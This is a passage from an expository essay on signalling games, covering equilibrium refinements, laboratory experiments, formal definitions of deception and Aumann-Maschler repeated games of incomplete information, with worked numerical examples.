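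The two types need different odds of acceptance, however. If the plaintiff accepts low offers with probability *a*, a careful defendant who makes one loses 6 − 3*a* on average and a negligent one loses 11 − 8*a*. A careful defendant would therefore prefer a low offer to a certain loss of 5 if *a* is above 1/3, but a negligent one would only if *a* is above 3/4. Careful defendants would want to make a low offer whenever negligent ones would, and also when *a* is between 1/3 and 3/4.

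Banks and Sobel's divinity condition does not allow the observer to respond to an unexpected move by raising the probability it assigns to the type that is harder to tempt. Under the stricter D1 rule, the observer must exclude a type if some other type would strictly prefer to deviate under every reply that would make the first type willing to deviate. If half the defendants are negligent, either rule removes the high-offer equilibrium. Under divinity, the plaintiff can assign a probability of at most 1/2 to negligence after a lower offer, which is too low to justify rejecting the offer.

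If 70% of defendants are negligent, only D1 removes the equilibrium. Under divinity, the plaintiff can still believe that a defendant who makes a low offer has a 70% chance of being negligent, so rejecting the offer earns 3.5 on average, compared with 3 from accepting it. Under D1, the plaintiff must treat a low offer as proof of care, however rare careful defendants are. In one partial pooling equilibrium that survives D1, all careful defendants and about 64% of negligent ones make the low offer, and the plaintiff accepts it three quarters of the time.

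D1 also extends the result for Spence's model to any number of types. With three types, a middling worker trying to stand out from the worst would need a level of education that the worst would refuse even for the top wage. But the middling worker can count only on a middling wage, which may not cover the cost of that education. As Wolitzky explains, the intuitive criterion therefore allows some pooling, while D1 leaves only the least-cost separating equilibrium. Vaccari follows the same idea in assuming that unexpected job applications come from the type with more to gain. These refinements do not help with costless messages. Banks notes that divinity does not restrict beliefs about them, because any type can send an unused message as easily as a used one.

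### Speeches, slips and different guesses

Cho and Kreps justified their criterion with an imaginary speech, in which the player who orders beer tells the observer, "I could gain from this only if I were strong, so treat me as strong." Wolitzky describes an objection known as the Stiglitz critique, which holds that if players can make such speeches, the model should include them and the conclusions that everyone draws from them.

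Those conclusions also apply to players who stay silent, which can undo the argument. Suppose 80% of workers have high productivity, nobody studies and employers pay everyone 1.8. Under the criterion, a worker with 0.3 units of education must have high productivity, because a low-productivity worker would net at most 1.7 by studying, less than the 1.8 from not studying. But if all the high-productivity workers start studying, employers will pay the rest only 1. Low-productivity workers will then want 0.3 units too, the wage for workers with that education will fall to 1.8, and high-productivity workers will net 1.65, less than they had at the start. The argument for excluding low-productivity workers depends on a wage of 1.8 for not studying, which employers stop paying once others act on the argument. Both types do even worse in the equilibrium that the criterion selects, where high-productivity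 workers net 1.5 and low-productivity workers net 1.

The breakfast game doesn't have this problem, because even if weak players also chose beer, as strong players do, nine in ten beer drinkers would be strong and the observer still wouldn't duel.

An unexpected move may also be an accident. Rasmusen describes a doctoral programme in economics, a subject that 90% of potential applicants hate. The university and the student each lose 10 if a hater is admitted and each gain 20 if a lover of economics is admitted. A rejected applicant loses 1. Suppose nobody applies in equilibrium. Haters lose by applying whether or not they are admitted, so under the intuitive criterion the university should assume that any applicant loves economics and admit them. But if both types are equally likely to apply by accident, 90% of applicants are haters, so the university is right to reject them and nobody has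 a reason to apply. The university should admit applicants only if lovers are more than four and a half times as likely as haters to apply. Whether they are depends on how common accidental applications are compared with deliberate ones, which the payoffs do not show.

Treating every surprise as a slip does not work as a general rule either. In the breakfast game, an observer who kept its prior after any unexpected breakfast would not duel. Weak players would then switch to quiche in the beer equilibrium, and strong players would switch to beer in the quiche equilibrium. The game's only two equilibria would therefore both fail.

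D1 also assumes that all types expect the same reply. Banks concedes that this may seem odd, since only one informed player is present, and that different types may guess differently. If careful defendants expected plaintiffs to accept a fifth of low offers and negligent defendants expected them to accept nine tenths, only negligent defendants would make low offers. The intuitive criterion excludes a type without relying on that type's guess. But a strong player in the quiche equilibrium gains 1 from choosing beer if the observer follows the criterion's argument and loses 1 if it doesn't, so the player should switch only if it thinks the observer is more likely than not to follow the argument.

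One reply to these objections is to build a model in which observers have some basis for interpreting every move. Wolitzky presents a version by Denti in which the observer incurs a cost to learn what the player had for breakfast. If nobody drank beer, the observer would not incur that cost to detect it, and so could not carry out a threat aimed only at beer drinkers. Strong players therefore drink beer in every equilibrium, and as the cost of looking falls towards zero, nearly all weak players do too. This result matches the intuitive criterion, though Wolitzky notes that the two methods do not always agree. Adding noise to the signal has a similar purpose, because any signal can then occur by chance. *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings* (Jeitschko and Normann, 2011) found that noise left its game with a single equilibrium, in which the types separate, and its laboratory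 data supported the theory.

Observers might also learn what an unusual move means before play settles into a stable pattern. Wolitzky reports that Clark and Fudenberg used such a learning process to derive a rule that is stricter than the intuitive criterion in every signalling game. Their model assumes a large population of long-lived players, who have far more time to experiment than people in a laboratory.

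### Brandts and Holt's experiments

Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt tested the intuitive criterion in 1992 with a simplified job market. *シグナリング・ゲーム実験における均衡と均衡化* (Suehiro, 2007), a Japanese survey of signalling experiments, describes their results in detail. Two thirds of workers had high ability. Workers chose whether to get an education, and employers, who saw only that choice, gave them a managerial or a simple job. Employers earned more by giving managerial jobs to high-ability workers and simple jobs to the others. Subjects changed partners at random and, after each round, learned the worker's true type only in their own pair.

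Two of the games, Game 1 and Game 3R, had the same two pooling equilibria. In one, everyone got an education, and in the other, nobody did. In both, employers gave managerial jobs to workers who made the same choice as everyone else. The criterion rules out the equilibrium without education in both games. Low-ability workers already get their highest possible payoff in that equilibrium, 140 in Game 1 and 190 in Game 3R, so only high-ability workers could gain by getting an education.

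The games differed in how attractive education looked to workers who had no idea what employers would do. In Game 1, education was better on average for high-ability workers and worse for low-ability ones. In Game 3R, it was the safe choice for low-ability workers, who got 160 or 100 with it and 190 or 10 without it. For high-ability workers, it was a gamble that gave either 190 or 10. Workers' choices in the early rounds (1 to 4 of Game 1 and 1 to 6 of Game 3R) fit this pattern.

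| Early rounds | Game 1 | Game 3R |
|---|---|---|
| High-ability workers who chose education | 40 of 40 | 20 of 51 |
| Low-ability workers who chose education | 5 of 24 | 11 of 21 |
| Educated workers who got managerial jobs | 44 of 45 | 14 of 31 |
| Uneducated workers who got managerial jobs | 5 of 19 | 35 of 41 |

Workers then moved towards whichever choice brought managerial jobs. Play in Game 1 settled on education for everyone, as the criterion predicts, but play in Game 3R settled on the equilibrium that the criterion rejects. In the last six rounds of Game 3R, 56 of 72 workers went without education, and 49 of those got managerial jobs. Brandts and Holt concluded that a theory of which equilibrium people reach "should be based on properties of the adjustment process".

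Suehiro defends the criterion against this conclusion by arguing that it concerns a settled equilibrium, where the observer's belief about an unused move rests on judgement alone. Employers in Game 3R had seen educated workers in the early rounds, and about a third of those workers had low ability. The employers' later beliefs may have come from that experience, which the criterion does not address. A fair test would need a settled equilibrium with no such history. The defence is logically sound, but it means the criterion is of little use to an observer who has watched players settle into an equilibrium, as most real observers have.

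Later experiments also suggest that early play matters. Brandts and Holt (1993), in *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, found that changing the payoffs could alter how play adjusted, and so which equilibrium emerged, even when the set of equilibria stayed the same. Anderson and Camerer (2000), in *Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Sender-Receiver Signaling Games*, reanalysed the same data and found that their account of learning predicted the direction in which people switched but not how fast. *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* studied firms that could waste money to signal their value to investors. The reasoning behind the criterion often predicted poorly there when another equilibrium was better for the players, as one is in the education example with a wage of 1.8.

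The intuitive criterion did better in other experiments. In *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990) used games that each had a more refined and a less refined equilibrium. Subjects tended to choose the more refined one up to the level of divinity, but not consistently beyond it. Play in both versions of Cooper, Garvin and Kagel's market game also moved towards equilibria that pass the intuitive criterion. However, Suehiro points out that the process seen in Game 3R, in which players began with simple guesses and then adjusted, explains those results equally well.

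### Treating an odd move as proof

An employer in Game 3R who applied the intuitive criterion would have taken education as proof of high ability, but 9 of the 16 educated workers in the last six rounds had low ability. Employers earned 175 for matching the job to the worker and 75 otherwise, so giving all 16 a managerial job would have earned an average of about 119, against 131 for simple jobs. Certainty would also have been unjustified in the first six rounds, when 11 of 31 educated workers had low ability, but managerial jobs would still have been the better choice. To act well, an observer needs to know only whether the likelihood ratio is large enough to change its best reply, though for a rare move it may have very few cases from which to estimate that.

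Players also change their behaviour when they know that an observer accepts a move as proof. In the breakfast game, drinking beer shows strength only while everyone else is eating quiche. Once the observer stops duelling beer drinkers and starts duelling quiche eaters, weak players drink beer too, and the observer's estimate of the chance that a beer drinker is strong returns to the original 90%.

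## What counts as deception when the observer expects imitation

A defender who expects imitation allows for it. In the visitor example with a prior of 1/2, a third of hostile visitors imitate benign ones, and after an ordinary request the defender correctly puts the probability that the visitor is hostile at 1/4. The defender seems to have made no mistake, but a hostile visitor makes that request only to be taken for a benign one, and the defender trusts such a visitor two times in five.

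### The argument that equilibrium rules out deception

The argument that imitation deceives nobody in equilibrium has four premises:

1. To deceive someone is to give them a false belief.
2. In equilibrium, the observer knows how often each type makes each move.
3. An observer who knows these rates and the prior, and applies Bayes' rule, assigns the right probability to each type after every move.
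4. Someone who assigns the right probabilities has no false belief.

In *Towards a Theory of Deception*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2005) accept that fully rational observers "cannot be deceived" because they understand the other player's strategy perfectly.

Bayes' rule guarantees the third premise, but the fourth is open to doubt. A probability of 1/4 is right for the group of visitors who make ordinary requests, but each of those visitors is either hostile or benign. When a hostile visitor makes an ordinary request, the defender's belief that it is hostile falls from 1/2 to 1/4, which is further from the truth. The defender knows that this happens in one visit out of six, but not in which visits.

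On average, the defender's beliefs do not get worse. When the visitor is hostile, the probability the defender assigns to hostility rises on average from 1/2 to 3/4, because two thirds of hostile visitors reveal themselves with large requests. Sobel (2019) makes the same distinction in *Lying and Deception in Games*, where a rational observer is not deceived "on average" but an informed player can still mislead it in particular cases.

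The first premise is too strict, because a player can profit even if the observer is not certain of the false belief. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, give the example of a big bet at poker. The bet may not convince an opponent that the bettor has a strong hand, but it can create enough doubt to make the opponent fold. The second premise is true in equilibrium by definition, but real observers often know much less about how each type plays.

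### Lying, deception and damage

Sobel separates three ideas that everyday language tends to run together. In these definitions, a message can be any move that the observer sees.

- **Lie:** a message with an accepted meaning that the informed player believes to be false.
- **Deceptive message:** a message that leaves the observer's belief further from the truth than another available message would have done.
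- **Damaging message:** a message that leads the observer to a reply that is worse for the observer, given the true type, than its reply to another available message.

Sobel makes "further from the truth" exact. Message *m* is deceptive if there is another message *n*, after which the observer would give the true type some probability, such that

belief after *m* = *p* × (belief after *n*) + (1 − *p*) × (a belief that gives the true type probability 0)

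for some *p* from 0 up to but not including 1. With only two types, this just means that *n* would have given the true type a higher probability.

Lying, deception and damage can each occur without the other two. Suppose every seller describes goods as one grade better than they are, and buyers subtract a grade. The sellers' claims are all lies, but they neither deceive nor damage the buyers, who learn the exact quality. Now suppose a hostile visitor can behave in one way that leaves a defender 60% sure it is hostile, or in another that leaves the defender 90% sure. Choosing the first is deceptive, but it is not a lie because the visitor states nothing, and it does no damage if the defender would block the visitor either way.

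Damage can occur without a false belief. In the earlier example, an adviser says "low" if a number is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above, and the observer responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. If the number is 0.35, "high" is true, and "low" would have made the observer certain of something false. But "high" leads the observer to act 0.30 away from the number, when "low" would have brought it within 0.20. The observer still gains on average by listening, since its average squared error is about 0.03, compared with 0.08 if it ignored the adviser.

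Under these definitions, a hostile visitor's ordinary request is deceptive, and it is damaging whenever the defender might trust it. Deception can therefore occur in equilibrium, but not in a separating equilibrium, where the observer always learns the truth, or against an observer whose beliefs do not depend on the message.

Sobel compares a message with the other messages the sender could have sent, not with the observer's prior. Suppose one visitor in five is hostile and every visitor makes an ordinary request. The request leaves the defender's belief that the visitor is hostile at 1/5. Sobel's definition still counts a hostile visitor's ordinary request as deceptive, because a large request would have revealed that the visitor was hostile. Sobel rejects the prior as a benchmark partly because it could make a message count as deceptive even if the informed player had no influence over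 the observer's beliefs.

### Deception without intentions

Biologists call some animals deceptive even though the animals are too simple to intend anything. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a definition for such cases in 2010. As Fallis and Lewis explain it, a signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the truth or raises the probability of any falsehood. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender uses it systematically, and the sender does better and the receiver does worse than they would have if the receiver had known the truth.

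Fallis and Lewis argue that Skyrms's test makes too many signals misleading. If a ball is under one of three cups and a player lifts an empty one, the probability that the ball is under each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is also empty, so Skyrms's test counts the evidence as misleading, although it only ruled out a false possibility. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez makes the related objection that Skyrms's definition labels some perfectly cooperative signalling deceptive.

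Fallis and Lewis instead call a signal misleading if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. They still require the sender to benefit, because this explains why the signal is no accident, but they drop the requirement that the receiver be harmed, to allow for white lies. They also want a stricter test of benefit. In one of their games, a misleading signal gives the sender a payoff of 4, which is more than the 0 it would get if the receiver knew the truth. But an uninformative signal would give it 12, so the sender may be making a mistake.

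Deception can still occur in equilibrium on this stricter account. In one example, females of an imaginary species are equally likely to be terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic. Amphibious females sometimes use a signal that comes mostly from terrestrial ones, which lowers the probability the male assigns to the sender being amphibious from 1/3 to 2/9. He takes her to the beach, where her payoff is 10 and his is 8. If he had known she was amphibious, he would have chosen the water, where her payoff is 2 and his is 10. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium.

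### The firefly's flash

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Skyrms considered this obviously deceptive. In the forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, Zack Davis analyses a simplified version in which a patch of forest contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2.

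At first only mates flash, so a firefly that sees a flash is certain that it has found a mate. When the first predators copy the flash, a firefly that sees it lowers its probability of a predator from 1/6 to 0, even though a predator is present. Once the prey have adapted to the copying, seeing a flash raises their probability of a predator from 1/6 to 1/3 and leaves a 2/3 probability of a mate. These probabilities are correct. Davis asks whether the flash is still deceptive once the prey take the copying into account.

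Fallis and Lewis originally answered that it is not. The flash only rules out an empty patch of forest, much as lifting an empty cup rules out one place for the ball. They called the predator sneaky but not deceptive. The definitions therefore disagree about some of the simplest cases of imitation:

| Imitation in equilibrium | Skyrms | Fallis and Lewis | Sobel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile visitor makes an ordinary request, prior 1/2 | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
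| Hostile visitor makes an ordinary request, prior 1/5 | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
| Predator copies the mating flash | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive, but damaging |

The last entry for Sobel assumes that a predator can only flash or stay dark, and that prey approach only when they see a flash. If all predators flash, a predator that stayed dark would convince the prey that nothing was there. This would not make the prey's belief any more accurate, but it would keep the prey away.

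The answer also depends on how we divide the possibilities. If the prey considers only whether a mate is present, a predator's flash raises the probability it assigns to a mate from 1/3 to 2/3, even though there is none. By Fallis and Lewis's own test, the flash is then misleading. One commenter on Davis's post similarly argues that the prey's belief about predators becomes more accurate while its belief about mates becomes less accurate, and that the belief about mates draws it in.

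The same commenter describes a seeker who asks a witness whether an object lies north, south, east or west. Two thirds of witnesses tell the truth, and the rest point in the opposite direction. If the object is in the north and a hostile witness says "south", the seeker's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3. But the probability for south rises to 2/3, so the seeker goes the wrong way. The logarithmic measure of accuracy improves, because it depends only on the probability given to the truth. The Brier score worsens from 0.75 to 0.89, because it adds up the squared errors over all four directions. Fallis and Lewis do not choose between these measures, so their test gives no clear answer here.

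Another comment shows that knowing liars exist can offer little protection. Suppose 49% of people are good, 49% are evil but truthful, and 2% are evil liars. Someone who claims to be good is then good with probability 49/51, or about 96%, so even observers who allow for liars will trust each one almost completely. A reply objects that strategic evil people would all lie, in which case the claim would carry no information. The example therefore works only if most evil people have some reason not to lie, such as a dislike of lying.

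Davis favours an idea from Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett that a signal gets its meaning from the part of the game where both players want the observer to know the truth. Mates and prey share that interest, so the flash means "a mate is here" and is false when a predator sends it. Fallis and Lewis later changed their minds about mimicry too. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they propose a new account of what signals mean, under which the mimic does mislead and deceive.

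Another approach starts from the observer's decision. The forum post *Formalizing Deception* defines evidence as deceptive if an ally who knew the truth would prefer the observer not to have seen it. Oddly, this makes a true but incriminating fact about an innocent suspect deceptive. In a later talk, *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception*, Sobel offered a family of definitions, each with a class of preferences for which behaviour is deceptive exactly when it harms the observer. This suggests choosing a definition to suit the observer's decision.

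### Observers who know only average behaviour

These disputes concern an observer who knows how often each type imitates. Ettinger and Jehiel (2010), in *A Theory of Deception*, instead consider an observer who knows only the other player's average behaviour across a group of situations and assumes that the player behaves this way in all of them. The average is correct, and the observer applies Bayes' rule properly. Its mistaken assumption resembles what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to underestimate how much a person's situation affects their behaviour.

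Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, argues that it is realistic to assume people know only average behaviour across situations, because they rarely have enough evidence to learn about each one separately. Common situations count for more in the average, so observers extrapolate from them to rare ones, and an informed player can exploit this.

Ettinger and Jehiel's 2005 paper gives the example of eye contact. Suppose half of people are manipulative and make eye contact only when they have something to gain, which happens in one encounter out of ten. Everyone else always makes eye contact. An observer who knows only how often each group makes eye contact overall will conclude that a person making eye contact has a 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 91%, chance of being non-manipulative. But when there is something to gain, everyone makes eye contact,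 so the correct probability in those encounters is 50%.

In another of their examples, which Sobel also analyses, two players play a game twice. The table shows how much the informed player gains and the observer loses in each round.

| Informed player's move | Observer plays L | Observer plays R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 5 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 7 |

Half of informed players play U in both rounds. The other half are strategic and play U first, then D. The observer plays L in the first round. It knows that strategic players choose U half the time overall, but not in which round. After seeing U, it puts the probability that the player is not strategic at 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. The correct probability is still 1/2, because both types start with U. Based on its estimate of 2/3, the observer expects another U with probability 5/6 and plays R, which loses it 5 on average. It would have lost 2.5 on average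 by playing L.

In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a fully rational observer can always limit its losses to a fixed amount, so the informed player gains nothing from a reputation. Ettinger and Jehiel show that a reputation can benefit the informed player even in these games if the observer knows only how players behave on average.

### An experiment with one important round

Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, tested these ideas with students in Paris. In each of 20 rounds, a sender learned whether a number was 0 or 1 and reported it to a receiver. The receiver chose a number from 0 to 1 and then learned the truth. Receivers earned more the closer their choice was to the truth, while human senders earned more the further it was from the truth. Round 5 counted five times as much as any other.

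One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. Receivers knew this, and knew that human senders lied about half the time overall, a rate the software enforced. A single lie therefore revealed that a sender was human. Ettinger and Jehiel were interested in the tactic of telling the truth for four rounds and lying in the fifth.

In equilibrium, human senders would use this tactic about 15% of the time and earn no more from it than from lying earlier. In the experiment, they used it 27.5% of the time. Senders who used it averaged 362 points over the first five rounds, compared with 297 for those who lied earlier.

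A receiver who reasoned only from the overall rate would think that a human sender had a 1 in 16 chance of telling the truth four times in a row. After four true reports, this receiver would be 80% sure that the sender was a computer and would see a 10% chance of a lie in round 5. In fact, 22% of all senders told four truths and then lied, slightly more than the share who were computers.

Among receivers who had seen four true reports, 59% trusted the sender at least as much in round 5 as before, and 24% became more cautious. Over the first five rounds, the trusting group averaged 627 points and the cautious group 701. The trusting group would have done better by ignoring the sender and choosing 0.5 every time, which guaranteed 675 points.

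Ettinger and Jehiel explain the results with a model in which three quarters of players reason from averages and a quarter are fully rational. They chose these shares to match how often senders used the tactic, so that match is not independent evidence for the model. The similar share of cautious receivers is better evidence. Variants of the experiment gave mixed support:

| Variant | Senders who used the tactic | Equilibrium prediction |
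|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 27.5% | 15% |
| One sender in ten is a computer | 25% | 7.5% |
| Round 5 counts ten times as much | 19% | 18% |
| Game ends after round 5 | 5% | 15% |

The second row clearly favours the coarse-reasoning model, which predicts no change from the main experiment. The third row is close to the equilibrium prediction. Ettinger and Jehiel acknowledge that neither theory explains the last row. In another variant, receivers knew that human senders gained from receivers' mistakes. The tactic earned senders 386 points in the first two games but only 285 in the last three, which suggests that receivers learned to guard against it.

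### Observers who count past moves

An observer may also have to work out the other player's strategy from past moves alone. In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) study a count-based learner, which chooses its next move using only the number of times the other player has made each move. One standard version picks the move that would have earned it the most against all past moves. This works well if the other player draws every move from the same probability distribution, but someone who behaves one way for a while and then switches can exploit it. A pool hustler does this by losing on purpose before playing for money, and an attacker can do it to a defender that learns from past attacks.

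Ahmadi and colleagues define non-deceptive play as announcing a fixed mixed strategy, meaning a set of probabilities for one's moves, and following it. They call the gain from doing anything better the deception bonus:

deception bonus = highest total payoff from any sequence of moves − (number of rounds × payoff per round from the best announced mixed strategy)

Ahmadi and colleagues treat randomising as unpredictability, not deception. They note that earlier work often takes the opposite view, for example by modelling deception as random bluffing in a simplified form of poker. Sobel also considers it typically deceptive for a player with private information to randomise in a game of pure conflict. By Ahmadi and colleagues' standard, a hostile visitor publicly known to imitate a third of the time would not be deceiving the defender.

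One of their games shows how large the bonus can be. The player chooses A or B, and the learner replies with A, B or C. If the learner matches the player's move, it wins 1 and the player loses 1. If it replies A to B or B to A, these payoffs are reversed. If it replies C, it gains a tiny amount and the player gets 0. The player's best announced strategy is to choose A and B equally often. The learner then prefers C, so the player earns 0.

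Suppose the player instead alternates B, A, B, A and so on:

| Round | Record so far | Learner's reply | Player's move | Player gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A | B | 1 |
| 2 | One B | B | A | 1 |
| 3 | One A, one B | C | B | 0 |
| 4 | One A, two Bs | B | A | 1 |
| 5 | Two As, two Bs | C | B | 0 |

The last two rows then repeat for the rest of the game. The player earns 51 over 100 rounds, and the bonus grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The pattern is easy to see, but the learner misses it because it ignores the order of moves.

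In other games there is no bonus. Ahmadi and colleagues describe one in which the learner does better with one reply than with the other, whatever the player does. The player would get 10 if the learner chose the worse reply, but no record of past moves can induce it to, so the player can earn at most 1 per round, which it gets without deception. In randomly generated games, the average bonus was much larger when the players' interests were exactly opposed than when their payoffs were independent.

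The best deceptive sequence can be hard to find. In one game where the player has only five moves, the player cannot earn anything before round 12,901. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that even getting within a constant factor of the best total payoff against the standard learner is NP-hard, including in games of pure conflict. Unless P = NP, no method can do this for every game in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. But this gives the learner little protection when the player has few moves to choose from, because dynamic programming, a standard technique, then finds the best sequence exactly.

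## How much a player with private information should reveal

A player facing a learner that only counts past moves can profit from a pattern the learner misses. An observer who remembers everything and knows how each type plays cannot be exploited this way, so the informed player's only advantage over this observer is its private information. Any move that uses this information also reveals some of it.

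Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how to manage this trade-off in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968. In their model, chance determines the informed player's type once, with known probabilities, and only that player learns it. Each type has its own table of payoffs. The two players repeatedly play the game for the chosen type, moving at the same time in each round and seeing each other's past moves. The game is zero-sum, so the observer loses whatever the informed player gains. Both care about their average payoff over a very long run.

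The observer doesn't see its payoffs during the game. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008) point out in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information* that if it did, it could quickly work out the type from them.

### Three games

How much the informed player should reveal depends on the payoffs. Three standard games, each with two equally likely types, show the possibilities. The first two payoff tables come from Aumann and Maschler and the third from Shmuel Zamir. The stories about plants and safes are only illustrations.

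Suppose a firm has a fault in one of its two plants. The fault is in plant 2 if the firm is type A and in plant 1 if it is type B. In each round the firm runs one plant and an inspector visits one. The firm loses 1 if the inspector visits the faulty plant while it is running.

| Firm runs | Type A, visit to plant 1 | Type A, visit to plant 2 | Type B, visit to plant 1 | Type B, visit to plant 2 |
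|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Plant 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The firm should always run the sound plant. This reveals its type in the first round, but the inspector cannot use that information, and the firm gets 0, its highest possible payoff. If it ignored what it knew and ran each plant half the time, it would lose 1/4 per round on average.

Now suppose an attacker can open only one of two safes, safe 1 if it is type A and safe 2 if it is type B. Each night the attacker tries one safe and the defender guards one. The attacker takes one unit if it tries the safe it can open and the defender guards the other. The defender counts its losses only at the end.

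| Attacker tries | Type A, guard at safe 2 | Type A, guard at safe 1 | Type B, guard at safe 2 | Type B, guard at safe 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the game lasted one night, the attacker would try the safe it can open and take 1/2 on average. In a long game, the defender would see this choice and guard that safe on every later night, so the attacker would get nothing more. The attacker does better by choosing a safe at random each night, whatever its type. It then takes 1/4 per night on average, and the defender never learns its type. No strategy earns more in the long run, so the attacker should spend half its nights at a safe it cannot open.

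In the third game, the observer has three possible moves.

| Informed player's move | Type A, Left | Type A, Middle | Type A, Right | Type B, Left | Type B, Middle | Type B, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the informed player reveals its type, the observer plays Middle against type A and Left against type B, and the informed player gets 0. If it ignores its type, the observer plays Right, where gains of 2 and losses of 2 cancel out, and the informed player again gets 0.

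It can get 1 by revealing part of what it knows. Before the first round, it holds a private lottery. Type A picks Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4, while type B uses the opposite probabilities. The player then makes the chosen move in every round. When the observer sees Top, Bayes' rule gives

probability of type A = (3/4 × 1/2) ÷ (3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2) = 3/4.

At this belief, the observer expects to lose 3 by playing Left, 1 by playing Middle and 1 by playing Right. Middle loses because the player may still be type B, and Right loses because a player who chose Top is more likely to be type A, which gains from the combination of Top and Right. If the observer sees Bottom instead, its belief in type A falls to 1/4, and it again expects to lose at least 1.

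The observer learns nothing after the first round. Type A and type B players who picked Top behave identically from then on, so every later move has a likelihood ratio of 1. After a thousand rounds of Top, an observer who knows the lottery's exact probabilities still puts the chance of type A at 3/4.

### Choosing what the observer will believe

The same method can produce other beliefs. By the splitting lemma, the informed player can give the observer any set of posteriors, as long as they average to the prior.

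To prove it, suppose the informed player wants to send message *s* with overall probability λ(*s*) and leave the observer with probability *p*(*k* | *s*) for each type *k*. These posteriors, weighted by λ, average to the prior *p*(*k*). Let type *k* send message *s* with probability

λ(*s*) × *p*(*k* | *s*) ÷ *p*(*k*).

Suppose a player wants to send message *s* with frequency λ(*s*) and have it lead to the posterior *p*(*k* | *s*) for each type *k*. If the prior probability of type *k* is *p*(*k*), that type sends *s* with probability λ(*s*) × *p*(*k* | *s*) / *p*(*k*). For each type, these probabilities add up to 1 because the posteriors average to the prior. The probability that the player is type *k* and sends *s* is then λ(*s*) × *p*(*k* | *s*). Adding this over types gives the intended frequency, and dividing it by λ(*s*) gives the intended posterior. In a repeated game, the player's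 own moves can serve as the messages.

The visitor example's equilibrium at a prior of 1/2 is a split of this kind, into posteriors of 1/4 and 1.

The best split depends on *u*(*p*), the most the informed player could guarantee per round by ignoring its type when the observer believes it is type A with probability *p*. This is the value of the average game, in which each payoff is the average of the two types' payoffs, weighted by *p* and 1 − *p*. If the player first splits the belief and then ignores its type, it can get any weighted average of *u* at beliefs that average to the prior under the same weights. The best such average is the value at the prior of the concave envelope of *u*, written cav *u*, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below *u*. With two types, the envelope has the shape of a string pulled tight over the graph of *u*.

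| Game | *u*(*p*) | Ignoring the type at *p* = 1/2 | Revealing it fully | Concave envelope at *p* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | −*p*(1 − *p*) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Safes | *p*(1 − *p*) | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Three replies | 0 at *p* = 0, 1/2 and 1; 1 at *p* = 1/4 and 3/4; straight lines between | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the plants game, the graph lies below the straight line between its ends, so the string runs straight from *p* = 0 to *p* = 1 and the firm should reveal everything. In the safes game, the string follows the arched graph exactly, so splitting gains nothing. In the game with three replies, the string runs flat between the graph's two peaks, which lie at the posteriors that the lottery produces.

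Aumann and Maschler proved that the value of the infinitely repeated game is cav *u*(*p*). This means the informed player can guarantee this average payoff, and the observer can prevent it from getting more. The informed player's guarantee follows from the splitting lemma. The player needs only one lottery, at the start, and can ignore its type from then on.

The theorem doesn't show how to compute the best lottery. Gilpin and Sandholm approximate it, because in some games the only optimal strategy uses irrational probabilities. They lay a grid over the possible beliefs, calculate *u* at each grid point and find the best split among those points. For a fixed number of types, the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of moves and the required accuracy. It grows much faster with the number of types.

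### Why a cleverer strategy does not help

More elaborate strategies, such as leaking a little information in every round, cannot give the informed player more than the envelope. To see why, suppose the observer knows the informed player's strategy, updates its belief after every move and plays the best strategy for the average game at its current belief. In any round, the informed player then gets at most *u* at that belief, plus whatever it gains by making its move depend on its type.

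Renault's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* bounds this bonus by proving that the informed player reveals exactly as much information as it uses. If attackers in the safes game try their own safe 60% of the time, each type's probability of trying each safe differs from the 50–50 average by 0.1, or 0.2 in total. The observer's belief moves from 1/2 to 0.6 or 0.4, which changes the probability of each type by 0.1, again 0.2 in total. The bonus is at most this total change in belief multiplied by the largest payoff in the game.

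An observer's belief can't keep changing by large amounts. Its expected change in each round is zero, given what the observer knows so far, so the expected squared changes add up to the expected square of the total change. For a probability that starts at *p* and stays between 0 and 1, that total is at most *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 1/4. Over *T* rounds, the average squared change is therefore at most 1/(4*T*), and the average change is at most 1/(2√*T*). With two types, the other type's probability changes by the same amount, so the average change summed over both types is at most 1/√*T*.

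Over 10,000 rounds, that is an average of 0.01 per round. The informed player may still reveal everything at once, as the firm does, but it can't do so repeatedly. In most rounds of a long game it must behave almost as if it did not know its type.

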